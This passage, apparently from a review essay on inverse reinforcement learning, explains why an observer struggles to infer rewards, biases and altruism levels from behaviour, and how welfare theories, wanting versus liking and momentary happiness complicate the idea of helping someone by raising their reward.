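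These are worst cases, since few learning algorithms would infer a reward of −1,000 for a hot curry. Most are built to favour smaller or simpler rewards, but the data can't show that this bias is right.

### More situations and other kinds of evidence

The robot can also use the locked door to test its theory. If Walter tries it once and then orders a takeaway, he evidently gets no pleasure from the attempt, and the robot can reject the shaped rewards. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that two environments, or two discount factors, can be enough to identify a reward up to an added constant if they differ in the right way. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows exactly when two are enough.

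These proofs assume that rewards depend only on the state and the action. If rewards can also depend on the next state, behaviour in environments with the same discount factor can't reveal whether the reward has been shaped, but shaping doesn't change which behaviour is optimal in any of them.

An observer who can choose the environments in which it watches an agent may need only a few to infer the agent's reward. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the number required grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. Walter's robot could change his environment by locking the kitchen door to see what he does, but he would probably object to being tested this way.

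The robot could also ask Walter to compare things. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons between short sequences of events can identify the reward for everything that is possible in an environment, without the ambiguity from shaping. Walter could say, for instance, whether he would rather walk into the kitchen or have nothing happen. This works only if his answers are inconsistent in a known way. Under the usual formula, he chooses chips over soup 73 percent of the time if chips are worth 1 more to him, and 95 percent if they are worth 3 more. If he always chose chips, the robot would learn that he prefers them but not by how much. Real people's inconsistencies may not follow that formula.

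Combining different kinds of data helps when they rule out different reward functions. Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds rule out much the same ones in a single environment, which is another reason to observe people in several.

### Not knowing how someone chooses

All of these results assume a known rule that connects what an agent wants with what it does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could learn without knowing this rule, which they call a *planner*. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all of a person's good sense, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy and has to work out both the planner and the reward.

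Here are four explanations of everything Walter does:

| What Walter finds rewarding | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| What we would normally suppose | He tries to get it, with some human mistakes |
| The exact opposite | He tries to avoid it, with the same mistakes |
| Nothing | He follows his habits, whatever the rewards |
| Doing whatever he in fact does | He takes the highest immediate reward |

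All four predict the same behaviour. A planner that ignores rewards can be combined with any reward function, so behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function. Observing Walter in more environments doesn't help, because a perfectly "anti-rational" Walter, who has the opposite tastes and always chooses what he likes least, behaves like the ordinary Walter in all of them.

Preferring the simplest explanation does little to separate the ordinary Walter from the anti-rational one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and adding just two minus signs to a program for the ordinary Walter turns it into a program for the anti-rational one. The two explanations at the bottom of the table are among the simplest, because they need little beyond Walter's policy, which every explanation has to reproduce.

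The sensible explanation is probably longer because it has to specify the person's biases. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human preferences would have to include how much of each price was a mistake. The claim that the sensible explanation is longer is a conjecture, and the rest of the argument holds only for reasonable programming languages, since one could invent a language in which any chosen explanation is short.

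The paper therefore shows that a machine cannot discover what people want from behaviour and a preference for simplicity alone. It leaves open whether a machine could do so with added assumptions about human psychology. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and argue that people must share many of them, since people often agree about who is being irrational. For example, assuming that people usually try to get what they want is enough to rule out the explanation that Walter is anti-rational.

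What people say about themselves can help too, but only if the robot assumes that they mostly mean what they say. A man who enjoys stew would say that he enjoys it, but so would a man who hates it and always says the opposite of what he means. Even with this assumption, the robot faces the harder problem of deciding which of Walter's ordinary choices are mistakes.

### When beliefs and biases look like preferences

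*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline after losing sleep over it. The student didn't want this result but, like many people, underestimated how long the work would take.

An observer can easily mistake this false belief for a preference. Suppose that on the last night a good sleep is worth 2 to the student and finishing on time is worth 5. The student thinks there is an 80 percent chance of finishing, so staying up to work seems worth 0.8 × 5 = 4, which is more than sleep, and they stay up. The real chance is 10 percent. An observer who assumes the student knows the real chance must conclude that finishing is worth more than 20 to them, since 0.1 × 20 = 2, the value of sleep, or that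 the student likes going without sleep.

Correcting for the wrong bias can be just as bad. Shah and colleagues point out that an AI might attribute the student's behaviour to a weakness for immediate pleasures and infer that the student enjoys writing late at night. It might then delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

Biases can also be informative if the observer knows about them. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes someone standing near a hole, with a reward on either side. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, and so reveals nothing about the rewards. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward.

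In games with several people, the observer also needs to know how deeply each person reasons about the others. *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games* (Tian, Tomizuka and Sun, 2021) explained real drivers' behaviour better by inferring this depth along with the rewards than by assuming in advance which driver led and which followed. *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* (Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath, 2023) recovered rewards close to the true ones in a simulated rescue task, but only when it started with suitable guesses about what the teammates might want.

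Skalse and Abate find that an observer who assumes a person is perfectly rational can learn something useful only if that assumption is exactly right. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality can be wrong about how the person chooses and still find the best policy, as long as the person takes the best action more often than any other in every situation. To rank the remaining policies correctly as well, the observer can be wrong only about how noisy the person's choices are. The student doesn't meet even the easier condition, because someone who always underestimates the work will usually make the wrong choice on the last night.

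### Learning biases and rewards together

Shah and colleagues tested whether a neural network could learn people's biases from data, so nobody would have to specify them. They simulated 12 kinds of demonstrator moving around 14 × 14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some demonstrators were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Half of the 12 kinds also chose their moves partly at random.

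The network served as the planner. In one version, the researchers first trained it on 7,000 examples with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. In another, they used no known rewards. They first trained the network to imitate a perfectly rational agent, then adjusted the network and the inferred rewards together. They scored each method by how much of the possible reward an agent could collect by acting on the inferred rewards.

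Learning the biases worked better than assuming a fixed rule. On average, the version that had seen some rewards scored 90 percent and the one that started by assuming rationality scored 86 percent. The same network scored 80 percent when it assumed noisy rationality and 67 percent when it assumed perfect rationality.

But using a network as the planner lowered the score when the demonstrator was perfectly rational. An exact planning method scored 98 percent, while the two learning versions scored between 86 and 89 percent. The exact method also scored at least 96 percent for four of the five biased demonstrators that chose without noise, although it made no allowance for their biases. Shah and colleagues suggest that, in this task, it is often enough to find the best square, which a biased demonstrator may still reach. The exact method was unreliable with noisy demonstrators, and scored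 only 9 percent for one that was otherwise rational.

Without the initial training on rational behaviour, the network's score fell to about 3 percent, but it became better at predicting what demonstrators would do on new maps. It correctly predicted 72 percent of the rational demonstrator's actions, compared with 64 percent when it had the initial training. It had found a planner and a reward that together explained the behaviour, but the reward was almost useless on its own. Armstrong and Mindermann describe this problem, and assuming that demonstrators are roughly rational largely solved it here. Real people may have biases that nobody simulated, and their biases may differ between tasks, whereas these methods assume they stay the same.

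### Predicting agents in new situations

Knowing an agent's reward would still not be enough to predict its behaviour, because its choices also depend on its beliefs. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study this problem for AI systems in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. To make prediction easier, they assume that the observer can see how well each outcome serves the AI's goal, and that the AI correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where it learned.

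In the main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the patients it has seen, A works for 40 percent and B for 60 percent. The hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who take another drug that controls their blood pressure. The AI could understand the disease in at least two ways that fit all the existing data. Under one, A would work for 20 percent of the new patients and B for 80 percent. Under the other, A would work for 80 percent and B for 40 percent, so nobody can tell from the AI's past behaviour which treatment it would choose for them.

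Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a decision after a known change of this kind. Roughly, this is easier when the new condition was already common in the old data, and observing the AI in more environments can narrow the possibilities further. The observer can rule out nothing if the AI learns that something has changed but not how, or if the AI's real goal differs from the one the observer sees and the relationship between the two is unknown.

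The proofs concern agents that maximise expected reward according to a consistent model of the world, and people may be harder to predict. Suppose Walter's robot knows exactly how much he enjoys a stew and replaces his old gas cooker with an induction hob. It still can't be sure that he will cook, because it has had no chance to learn whether he thinks induction hobs are safe.

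## Can self-interest be told apart from concern for others?

Anna works next to a heavy door, and Ben keeps his tools behind it. Whenever he comes by, she opens it for him. Perhaps she enjoys opening the door and gets an intrinsic reward of +1 from it. Or perhaps she dislikes getting up, which gives her an intrinsic reward of −1, but she cares about Ben. He gains 6 from reaching his tools, so if her altruism level is 0.5, opening the door is worth −1 + 0.5 × 6 = +2 to her, and she opens it in this case too.

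Watching her with Ben for longer doesn't settle the question. Suppose she opens the door 88 percent of the time, as the usual formula for noisy choices predicts for an action worth 2 more than doing nothing. Concern for Ben would explain this, but so would a liking of +2 for opening doors and no concern for him.

Now Clara joins them. She passes the door as often as Ben does but gains nothing from having it open. If Anna likes opening it, she should open it for Clara 88 percent of the time too. If she opens it for Ben's sake, opening it for Clara is worth −1 to Anna, and she should do it only 27 percent of the time.

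A helper that wrongly concludes that Anna enjoys opening the door will leave it to her, and she will keep doing a chore she dislikes. A helper that correctly infers her dislike will open the door itself. Ben still gains 6, Anna no longer loses 1, and her effective reward rises from 2 to 3. A helper can also make the opposite mistake and take away a small pleasure by opening the door for someone who likes doing it.

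### The altruism-level model

Villin and Dimitrakakis study the general version of this problem. In a group of n agents, the effective reward of agent i is

effective reward of i = intrinsic reward of i + (λᵢ ÷ (n − 1)) × (sum of the others' intrinsic rewards)

where λᵢ is agent i's altruism level. Dividing by n − 1 turns it into a weight on the average companion. If Ben and Clara are both at the door, Anna's level of 0.5 gives each of them a weight of 0.25, and opening it is worth −1 + 0.25 × 6 + 0.25 × 0 = +0.5 to her.

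Two familiar kinds of game are special cases, and most real situations fall somewhere between them. If everyone's level is −1, the effective rewards always add up to zero, as in chess. If everyone's level is n − 1, all the agents have the same effective reward, as the human and the robot do in an assistance game.

The observer sees only what the agents do and has to infer both their intrinsic rewards and their altruism levels. For their proofs, Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that the agents have settled into a *quantal response equilibrium*, in which each agent favours the actions that are better for it, given how the others actually behave, but sometimes chooses worse ones. They also assume that all the agents' choices are equally random and that the observer knows how random they are.

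### Why the observer needs more than one group

Even an observer who knows every agent's altruism level can recover the intrinsic rewards only up to shaping from the behaviour of a single group. A lone agent's behaviour leaves the same ambiguity, which observing the agent in a second environment can remove. Villin and Dimitrakakis point out that an agent's companions are part of its environment, so observing it with different companions can also remove the ambiguity.

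The shaped rewards that made Walter seem to love walking into his kitchen gave him 8 for going there, which is his true reward of −1 plus a bonus of 0.9 × 10. If a housemate blocked the doorway half the time, the bonus would have to be 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 to leave his behaviour unchanged, and the total would be 3.5. A single reward function can't assign both 8 and 3.5 to the same action, so an observer who has seen Walter with and without the housemate can reject the shaped rewards.

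The main theorem assumes a pool with one more agent than each group holds. If the observer sees each agent in two groups, and those groups differ enough, the agents' behaviour determines every altruism level exactly and every intrinsic reward up to an added constant. Three groups can be enough, which for Anna, Ben and Clara would be the three possible pairs. The observer needs to see Ben with Clara because, unlike us, it doesn't know in advance that Ben gains 6 from the door and Clara gains nothing.

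An agent's two groups "differ enough" when they meet what the paper calls the *rank condition*. The condition compares two lists, one for each group, of where each of the agent's actions tends to lead from each situation, given how its companions behave. A false reward function fits both groups only if both lists allow the same shaping. The condition holds when the only shaping that both lists allow is adding the same number everywhere. If Anna's companions behaved identically in both groups, the two lists would match and the second group would add no information.

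The proof considers what would have to change if an altruism level were wrong. Suppose someone proposes that Anna's level is 1 and not 0.5. Something must cancel the extra concern for Ben, or the theory will predict different behaviour. There are three candidates:

- Anna's expected future reward can't cancel it. The rank condition lets this change only by a constant, but her extra concern varies from one situation to another.
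- Her own intrinsic rewards can't cancel it either, because the amount to subtract depends on what her companions do and so differs between groups.
- Halving Ben's rewards would work for Anna, since 1 × 3 is the same as 0.5 × 6. But Ben would then have less at stake and would choose less consistently in his own groups.

The last step relies on everyone's choices being equally random, since otherwise Ben could have less at stake but choose more carefully.

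Villin and Dimitrakakis acknowledge that the rank condition is hard to check in practice and an observer can't freely choose who works with whom. They recommend using whatever groups are available and expressing the result as probabilities.

### Two ways to infer the numbers

Two methods for telling self-interest apart from concern for others are based on Bayes' rule. The *direct* method proposes intrinsic rewards and altruism levels for all the agents, computes the equilibrium they would lead to in each group, and checks how probable the observed moves are in that equilibrium. This is slow because every proposal requires computing new equilibria.

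The *policy-based* method starts from behaviour. It first works out which policies each group is probably following, without considering rewards at all. It then gives each candidate explanation a weight proportional to

prior probability × exp(−c × gap)

for each group, and multiplies the results together. The gap measures how far the group's policies are from making sense under that explanation, and c sets how strictly the observer expects people to act sensibly.

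The gap that worked best is the *policy stability gap*. The method calculates it as follows:

1. For each agent, find the value of every action under the proposed rewards and altruism levels, assuming that everyone goes on behaving as they do now.
2. Use the usual formula to turn these values into the probabilities with which the agent should choose each action.
3. Compare these with the agent's actual probabilities, using a standard measure of difference (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) that is 0 when they match, and add up the differences over all situations.
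4. Take the largest total for any agent in the group.

Suppose Anna opens the door for Ben 88 percent of the time and for Clara 27 percent of the time. If she just liked opening it, she should open it 88 percent of the time for both, so this reading has a gap of 0 with Ben but about 1.0 with Clara. The reading that she acts for Ben's sake has no gap with either. With c = 5, the gap with Clara multiplies the first reading's weight by about e⁻⁵, reducing it to less than 1 percent of its previous value.

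The researchers also tried a gap that measures how much an agent could gain by switching to its best possible policy. Calculating this gap takes more computation because the method has to find the best policy first. They say it is unclear whether either gap captures the ways people are irrational.

### Tests on random games

Villin and Dimitrakakis first tested the methods on randomly generated games with 512 states. Three agents from a pool of four played at a time, so there were four possible groups. Each agent had an altruism level between −5 and 5. Every method received 200 records of play in total, each 1,000 steps long.

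The researchers compared their methods with two earlier ones, MAAIRL and MAMQL, the second of which comes from *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* (2025). They had both estimate an altruism level but didn't adapt them to learn from several groups. In the table, random guessing would produce an altruism error of 1. The reward errors are on a separate scale, and lower is better for both.

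| Method | Altruism error, one group | Altruism error, four groups | Reward error, one group | Reward error, four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy-based, stability gap | 0.352 | 0.024 | 0.474 | 0.065 |
| Policy-based, best-policy gap | 1.431 | 0.392 | 1.003 | 0.338 |
| Direct | 0.059 | 0.040 | 0.120 | 0.091 |
| MAMQL | 0.855 | – | 1.526 | – |
| MAAIRL | 3.313 | – | 1.555 | – |

The policy-based method's altruism error fell by a factor of about 15 when it used data from four groups instead of one, with no more data overall. The direct method did well with only one group, which is surprising because the rewards are ambiguous in theory in that case. It probably helped that the simulated agents behaved exactly as the method assumes, and its starting assumption that most rewards are close to zero may have favoured the right candidates. The direct method took over an hour and a half on average,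 compared with about six minutes for the policy-based method.

The direct method was less reliable in a second set of games, where four agents from a pool of six played at a time. It got worse with more data, perhaps because equilibria became harder to fit. Records from one group of four were rarely enough for any method. Using five of the fifteen possible groups helped a great deal, but adding more groups left fewer records of each.

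The reward estimates in the appendix depend heavily on the observer's starting assumptions. When Villin and Dimitrakakis treated almost all intrinsic rewards as equally likely beforehand, their estimates were no better than random guesses. The estimates were also poor when they held the rewards too close to zero. The methods struggled with agents that acted almost at random and with agents that almost never made mistakes. The theorem describes what unlimited data could reveal, so a helper with a few hundred records still needs sensible starting assumptions about what people are like.

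### A kitchen with unfriendly chefs

The second experiment tests whether better inference makes a better helper. It uses a small kitchen based on the video game Overcooked, with 3,420 states. Chefs carry tomatoes to a pot, cook soup and deliver it. They can pass each other ingredients or get in each other's way, for example by blocking the pot.

Two of three chefs work each shift. One finds delivering soup rewarding, another cooking it, and the third both. Their altruism levels lie between −0.25 and 0, so at best they are indifferent to one another.

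The researchers inferred the chefs' rewards from 1,000 records of play, then replaced one chef with an AI partner that acted on

inferred reward of the chef it replaced + λ × inferred reward of the remaining chef

λ ranged from −8 (extremely hostile) to 8 (extremely kind). The remaining chef looked after only itself. The chef's expected reward was then compared with what it would have been with an AI partner that knew everyone's true rewards.

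| How the AI partner learned | Groups seen | Error in inferred rewards | Error in the chef's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy-based, stability gap | 3 | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| Policy-based, stability gap | 1 | 0.225 | 0.330 |
| MAMQL | 1 | 0.330 | 0.450 |

With three groups, the AI partner behaved almost as if it had been given the true rewards, at every setting from hostile to kind, although it had never seen a kind chef. An AI partner that only copied the chefs did worst, with an error of 0.548.

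With MAMQL, raising λ did not make the chef better off, and in some cases made it worse off. This can happen when an observer mistakes spite for a personal preference. Suppose a chef stands in front of the pot to annoy a colleague, and its AI partner concludes that the chef likes standing there. The more the partner tries to help the chef, the more it will do to keep the chef there, and the less soup anyone will deliver.

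MAMQL performs well at its intended task. In two of its designers' test environments, its agents earned about as much reward as the experts they learned from. An AI can therefore reproduce a group's behaviour and still be wrong about what its members like.

The gap between 0.025 and 0.450 exaggerates the difference between the two methods, because only one of them used observations of three groups. When both used one group, the errors were 0.330 and 0.450, so most of the improvement came from observing the chefs in different groups.

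The experiment also provides weaker evidence about altruism levels than about rewards. The policy-based method's altruism error was 0.008, where 1 again stands for random guessing. If a random guess can be anything from −5 to 5, an error of 0.008 means the estimates were typically off by about 0.26, which is as wide as the whole range from which the chefs' levels came. This error did no harm here because the designers chose the AI partner's own λ, and the partner needed only the chefs' intrinsic rewards.

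### Where people depart from the model

The agents in this model know each other's intrinsic rewards. Villin and Dimitrakakis consider this assumption reasonable for people who are familiar with each other. They need it because agents still learning about each other would keep changing their behaviour. Among strangers, however, a person's behaviour also depends on what they believe about the other person.

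Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, analyses this using the same kind of weight on another's payoff. The setting is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each choose whether to cooperate. Suppose Anna and Ben get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that person gets 0 and the other gets 4. With an altruism level of 0.5, Anna's totals are:

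| | Ben cooperates | Ben doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Anna cooperates | 3 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.5 | 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2 |
| Anna doesn't | 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 4 | 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3 |

She should cooperate only if she thinks there is at least a two-thirds chance that Ben will. If she thinks the chance is lower, she will refuse, even if he would have cooperated. An observer who assumes that she knows Ben well will then conclude that her altruism level is below one third, when she refused only because she doubted him.

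Hashidate proves that games like this one, where the fear of being exploited outweighs the temptation to exploit, can have both a cooperative and an uncooperative equilibrium, even when everyone has the same accurate beliefs about how altruistic people are in general. This is also a problem for the direct method, which assumes that a given set of rewards leads to only one equilibrium. If Anna and Ben both have a level of 0.5 and both know it, they could settle into either cooperating or not cooperating.

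Some methods do not assume that agents know each other's goals from the start. *DIML* (2026) gives the example of the method Wu and colleagues tested in their rescue task.

A single weight on others' payoffs may also be too simple to describe human motives. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, had people choose repeatedly between two ways of sharing out payoffs and predict each other's choices. Suppose Anna prefers 3 each to 4 for herself and 1 for Ben. An altruism level above 0.5 would explain this, but so would a dislike of inequality. Offering her a choice between 3 each and 3 for her with 5 for Ben can separate the two explanations. She should let Ben have the 5 if she cares about his payoff, but keep the even split if she dislikes inequality.

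Of the 526 formulas that Stanley and colleagues compared, the best-fitting one had separate terms for concern about the other person's payoff, for being behind and for being ahead. The altruism-level model has only the first term, so it can represent a dislike of inequality only as concern, spite or taste. A helper using this model could therefore conclude that Anna wants Ben to have more when she actually wants them to have the same amount, no matter how many groups it observed.

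In the same study, most people put some weight on a stranger's payoff but weighted their own about nine times as heavily, which corresponds to an altruism level of roughly 0.1 if we ignore the other terms. Villin and Dimitrakakis treated every level from −5 to 5 as equally likely at the start, and they suggest that a range centred on self-interest would be better once real data are available. People's initial guesses about each other were also partly wrong. They expected others to mind being behind more than being ahead, but people's choices showed the reverse.

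All the demonstrations in the random games and the kitchen came from simulated agents that followed the equilibrium model. The methods also require knowledge of how the world responds to every action. The kitchen was the largest that would fit in the graphics card's memory.

In *MA-UITD*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a different method to infer separate rewards for each mouse in five pairs of real mice. Both mice in a pair had to go to the same place to earn a reward, and one usually led while the other followed. The leader's inferred reward depended mostly on its own location, whereas the follower's rose sharply when it was close to the leader.

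A follower mouse got its reward by staying close, so what looks like attachment may be self-interest. The method gives each mouse a single reward function and doesn't divide it into self-interest and concern. Zhang and colleagues look for rewards compatible with the behaviour and don't claim to have found the true ones, because rewards in such games can't be identified without further assumptions.

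### Learning altruism from human players

The altruism-level model also assumes that an agent's level stays the same over time and towards everyone. An experiment with 300 people in the United States suggests that it doesn't. *Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI could learn a community's values by watching its members, much as a child does. The experiment used another version of Overcooked, in which two chefs had separate kitchens and separate scores. The left-hand chef had onions close to the stove, while the right-hand chef had to walk much further for them. The left-hand chef could pass onions across a bridge, but doing so left less time for cooking.

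Participants played the left-hand chef first. They didn't know that their partner was a computer program, which called for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed. The 110 participants who identified as Latino shared an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, compared with 0.14 for the 190 who identified as White. Sharing varied a good deal within each group, with standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.21, so group was a poor guide to how much a person would share. The groups also differed in gender balance and political leaning.

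In the second round, participants moved to the right-hand kitchen, and half of them had a partner who passed them onions. When they returned to the left-hand kitchen, those who had received help shared about twice as many onions as before, while the others shared about the same number. An observer who assumed a constant altruism level would have to attribute the increase to something else, such as a new preference for passing onions.

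The researchers then used inverse reinforcement learning on the first round to infer one reward function for each group. On a scale where having onions in one's own pot has a reward of 1, the reward for seeing the other chef with an onion was 0.27 for the Latino group and 0.08 for the White group. In six new kitchen layouts, AI agents with the Latino group's reward function always valued sharing more highly than those with the White group's.

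Oliveira and colleagues also used the weights in a different task. An AI agent with a regular income could keep its money or give some to a poorer agent. Its reward was 1 at each step while it had money, plus 0.27 or 0.08 while the other agent had money. The agent with the weight of 0.27 donated more often. But the researchers chose to treat money as equivalent to onions, and they didn't check whether people from the two groups would donate in the same pattern. Participants in the original game received a fixed payment, so they lost points but no money by sharing.

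The study used real people, unlike the kitchen with unfriendly chefs, but its design can't separate concern for others from personal taste. The 0.27 is a reward for the other chef having an onion. It isn't a level of altruism, because the method never infers what that onion is worth to the other chef. Players may have shared because they cared about the other chef's score, because they felt they ought to answer a call for help, or because they liked using the bridge.

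For these players, Clara's counterpart would be a partner who called for help just as often but had plenty of onions beside the stove. Players who shared out of concern should mostly stop passing onions to this partner, while those who enjoyed passing them should continue.

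## Is an agent better off when its reward goes up?

Suppose Walter's robot knows his intrinsic rewards exactly, keeps his concern for Ruth separate, and can raise his reward every evening. Whether this does him any good depends on what welfare is, and on whether "reward" means a signal of how good an experience is or a rule that makes sense of his choices.

### Three theories of welfare

Philosophers use "welfare" or "well-being" to mean what is good for someone in itself. Money is good for a person only because of what they can do with it, so it is not part of their welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* and the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) both sort theories of welfare into three families.

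According to *hedonism*, welfare consists of pleasure and the absence of pain. A hedonist should approve of the robot if the reward it raises is pleasure and the robot counts all of Walter's pleasure, including next year's. Chips would then be the right dinner unless his lack of vitamin D eventually made him miserable.

According to *desire theories*, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want, whether or not they feel anything when they get it. If Walter wants Ruth to do well in a distant city, her success is good for him even if he never hears of it. A reward function fitted to his choices seems close to this idea, but intrinsic reward leaves out what he wants for Ruth. This keeps the robot from counting Ruth's welfare twice, but on a desire theory it also means that the robot no longer serves all of Walter's welfare.

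*Objective list theories* hold that some things, such as friendship or knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. On this view, the evening with Ruth might do Walter more good than any dinner. His reward is only evidence of his welfare, and weak evidence if he doesn't much enjoy what is good for him.

A good deal of evidence suggests that people don't reliably choose what they enjoy most. If they did, hedonists and desire theorists could often agree on what a helper should do.

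### Choices and experiences

*Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) distinguishes two meanings of "utility". *Decision utility* is the weight an outcome has in someone's choices, and *experienced utility* is how good or bad the outcome feels. Its example is a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. He gasps each time, forgets, and is as likely to use that toaster the next morning as the other one. An observer who inferred his rewards from his choices would conclude that he finds the toasters equally good.

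People with normal memories make similar mistakes. Kahneman and his co-authors describe an experiment in which 32 people put a hand in painfully cold water twice. The short trial lasted 60 seconds at 14°C. The long trial began with the same 60 seconds, then continued for another 30 seconds as the water slowly warmed to 15°C. When participants chose which trial to repeat, 69 percent picked the long one, although it included all the pain of the short one and more. Another 37 people did the experiment without reporting their pain during the trials, and 65 percent picked the long one.

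This is probably because people remember an episode by its most intense moment and its end, and largely ignore how long it lasted. Most participants felt the pain ease in the last 30 seconds, from an average of 8.5 to 4.4 on a 14-point scale. If 8.5 was also the peak, the average of peak and end is 8.5 for the short trial and (8.5 + 4.4) ÷ 2 = 6.45 for the long one. Of the 21 whose pain eased in this way, 17 chose the long trial, compared with 5 of the other 11.

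A helper that learned from these choices would keep people's hands in cold water for longer. Asking them afterwards would not correct the mistake, because their answers come from the same memories. In a study of 682 colonoscopy patients, doctors left the instrument in place about a minute longer for half of them. The extra minute was uncomfortable, but those patients remembered the procedure as less unpleasant.

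Kahneman and colleagues propose adding up experience moment by moment instead. They prove that this follows from three conditions: adding a neutral period changes nothing, improving any moment never makes the whole worse, and replacing one part with a better part makes the whole better. Each moment's reading may first need converting to a suitable scale, but the moment's timing doesn't matter.

This conflicts with the discounting in most reinforcement learning. Walter, with a discount factor of γ = 0.5, ordered a takeaway instead of cooking a stew. If his rewards measure his enjoyment, he got 4 + 1 = 5 over the two evenings and would have got 2 + 4 = 6 from the stew. A helper that copied his discount factor would also favour the takeaway, even though he would enjoy the stew more overall.

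The experiments cover only short episodes in which people had little to do. When people compared long and short trials side by side on paper, they almost always chose the short one. Kahneman and colleagues offer their method for cases where someone has already decided that experience is the right standard, and they don't claim that pleasure is all that matters.

### Wanting and liking

The people in the cold-water experiment misremembered how unpleasant it was. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes a deeper split between the urge to pursue something and the pleasure of having it, which the brain produces separately. The paper calls the urge "wanting", in quotation marks because it need not be conscious, and the pleasure "liking".

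Much of the evidence concerns dopamine, a chemical messenger that many scientists once took to be the source of pleasure. Rats lick their lips when they taste something sweet, much as babies do. When researchers destroyed 98 to 99 percent of the dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains, the rats no longer ate, drank or pursued any reward, but they still licked their lips normally when sugar solution was put in their mouths. When researchers stimulated the dopamine system instead, rats pursued food harder without showing more signs of liking it. Lip-licking is an indirect measure of pleasure, but studies of people have found something similar. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who lack dopamine, rated milkshakes as highly as other people did, even when they were apathetic about getting them.

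Robinson and Berridge argue that repeated drug use can leave vulnerable people with a lastingly oversensitive dopamine system, so that they "want" a drug more and more without liking it more. In one study, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless, but pressed the cocaine button more often. Inverse reinforcement learning would correctly find that something about the cocaine button drove their choices, but nothing in their reports suggests they enjoyed the drug.

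Other researchers explain addiction mainly by the distress of withdrawal. Robinson and Berridge accept that many people take drugs to relieve that distress, but point out that people also relapse months or years after quitting, when withdrawal is over. Under either explanation, a helper can't reliably judge how much good a drug does someone by how strongly they pursue it.

Researchers have made rats "want" something painful. In *Wanting what hurts*, Nguyen and Berridge (2025) used laser light to stimulate neurons in part of the amygdala whenever a rat came within two centimetres of an electrified rod. Ordinary rats touched the rod a few times and then kept away, receiving an average of 1.75 shocks per session over three days. The stimulated rats received about 14, and when the researchers put a barrier in front of the rod, they repeatedly climbed over it.

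The shocks probably still hurt. The rats flinched when they touched the rod, and when the researchers switched off the laser, most of the attraction disappeared almost at once. The rats could have got the laser by standing near the rod without touching it, but none did, so they weren't putting up with the shocks just to get the laser. Nguyen and Berridge add that the rats may have "wanted" the rod and not the shocks. Even so, a helper that inferred the rats' rewards from their behaviour would take away the barrier.

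### A mind with its reward flipped

In *The revealed preference orthogonality thesis*, MacDermott takes this separation to its limit with an imaginary machine that has three parts:

1. a reward signal, which a mind experiences as pleasure or pain
2. a reinforcement learning algorithm, which chooses the machine's actions
3. a wrapper between them, which flips the signal before the algorithm receives it

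If touching a hot stove feels like −10 to the mind, the algorithm receives +10 and learns to seek out hot stoves. The mind suffers more as the machine gets better at earning reward. Someone who watched the machine for long enough would infer that it likes hot stoves, and a helper that acted on this inference would heat stoves for it, making the mind suffer more.

The machine resembles the anti-rational Walter, who always chooses what he likes least. But MacDermott is concerned with what we owe such a system if we already know how it works. He suggests separating kindness towards conscious minds, which comes from our values, from kindness towards agents. We might have strategic reasons to help an agent reach its goals, such as getting help in return, but those reasons don't make the help good for any mind inside it.

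A helper that judged others by its own reward, like Empathic DQN, would do better here. If burns were bad for the helper, it would pull the machine away from the stove. But it would also pull away a machine that really did enjoy heat, which would be the opposite mistake.

Evolution makes it unlikely that an animal would consistently pursue what feels bad and avoid what feels good. As Kahneman and colleagues note, pain works as a "stop" signal, and an animal that sought out injuries would not last long. But natural selection favours survival and reproduction, not pleasure, so what animals pursue can still differ somewhat from what they enjoy. Nothing comparable keeps the two aligned in a machine, if machines can have experiences at all, and a programmer could reverse the relation between them by adding a single minus sign.

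### Happiness as surprise

Even when a reward is pleasant, more of it may not make someone happier for long. In *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being* (Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues, 2014), 26 people in a brain scanner made 150 choices each between a sure amount of money and a gamble. Every two or three choices, they rated how happy they were at that moment. Their money grew from £20 to an average of £28.51, but their happiness didn't rise. It averaged 60 out of 100 at the start and 54 at the end, a difference that could be due to chance.

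The formula that best explained the ratings was

happiness = baseline + w₁ × recent sure rewards + w₂ × recent expected winnings + w₃ × recent surprises

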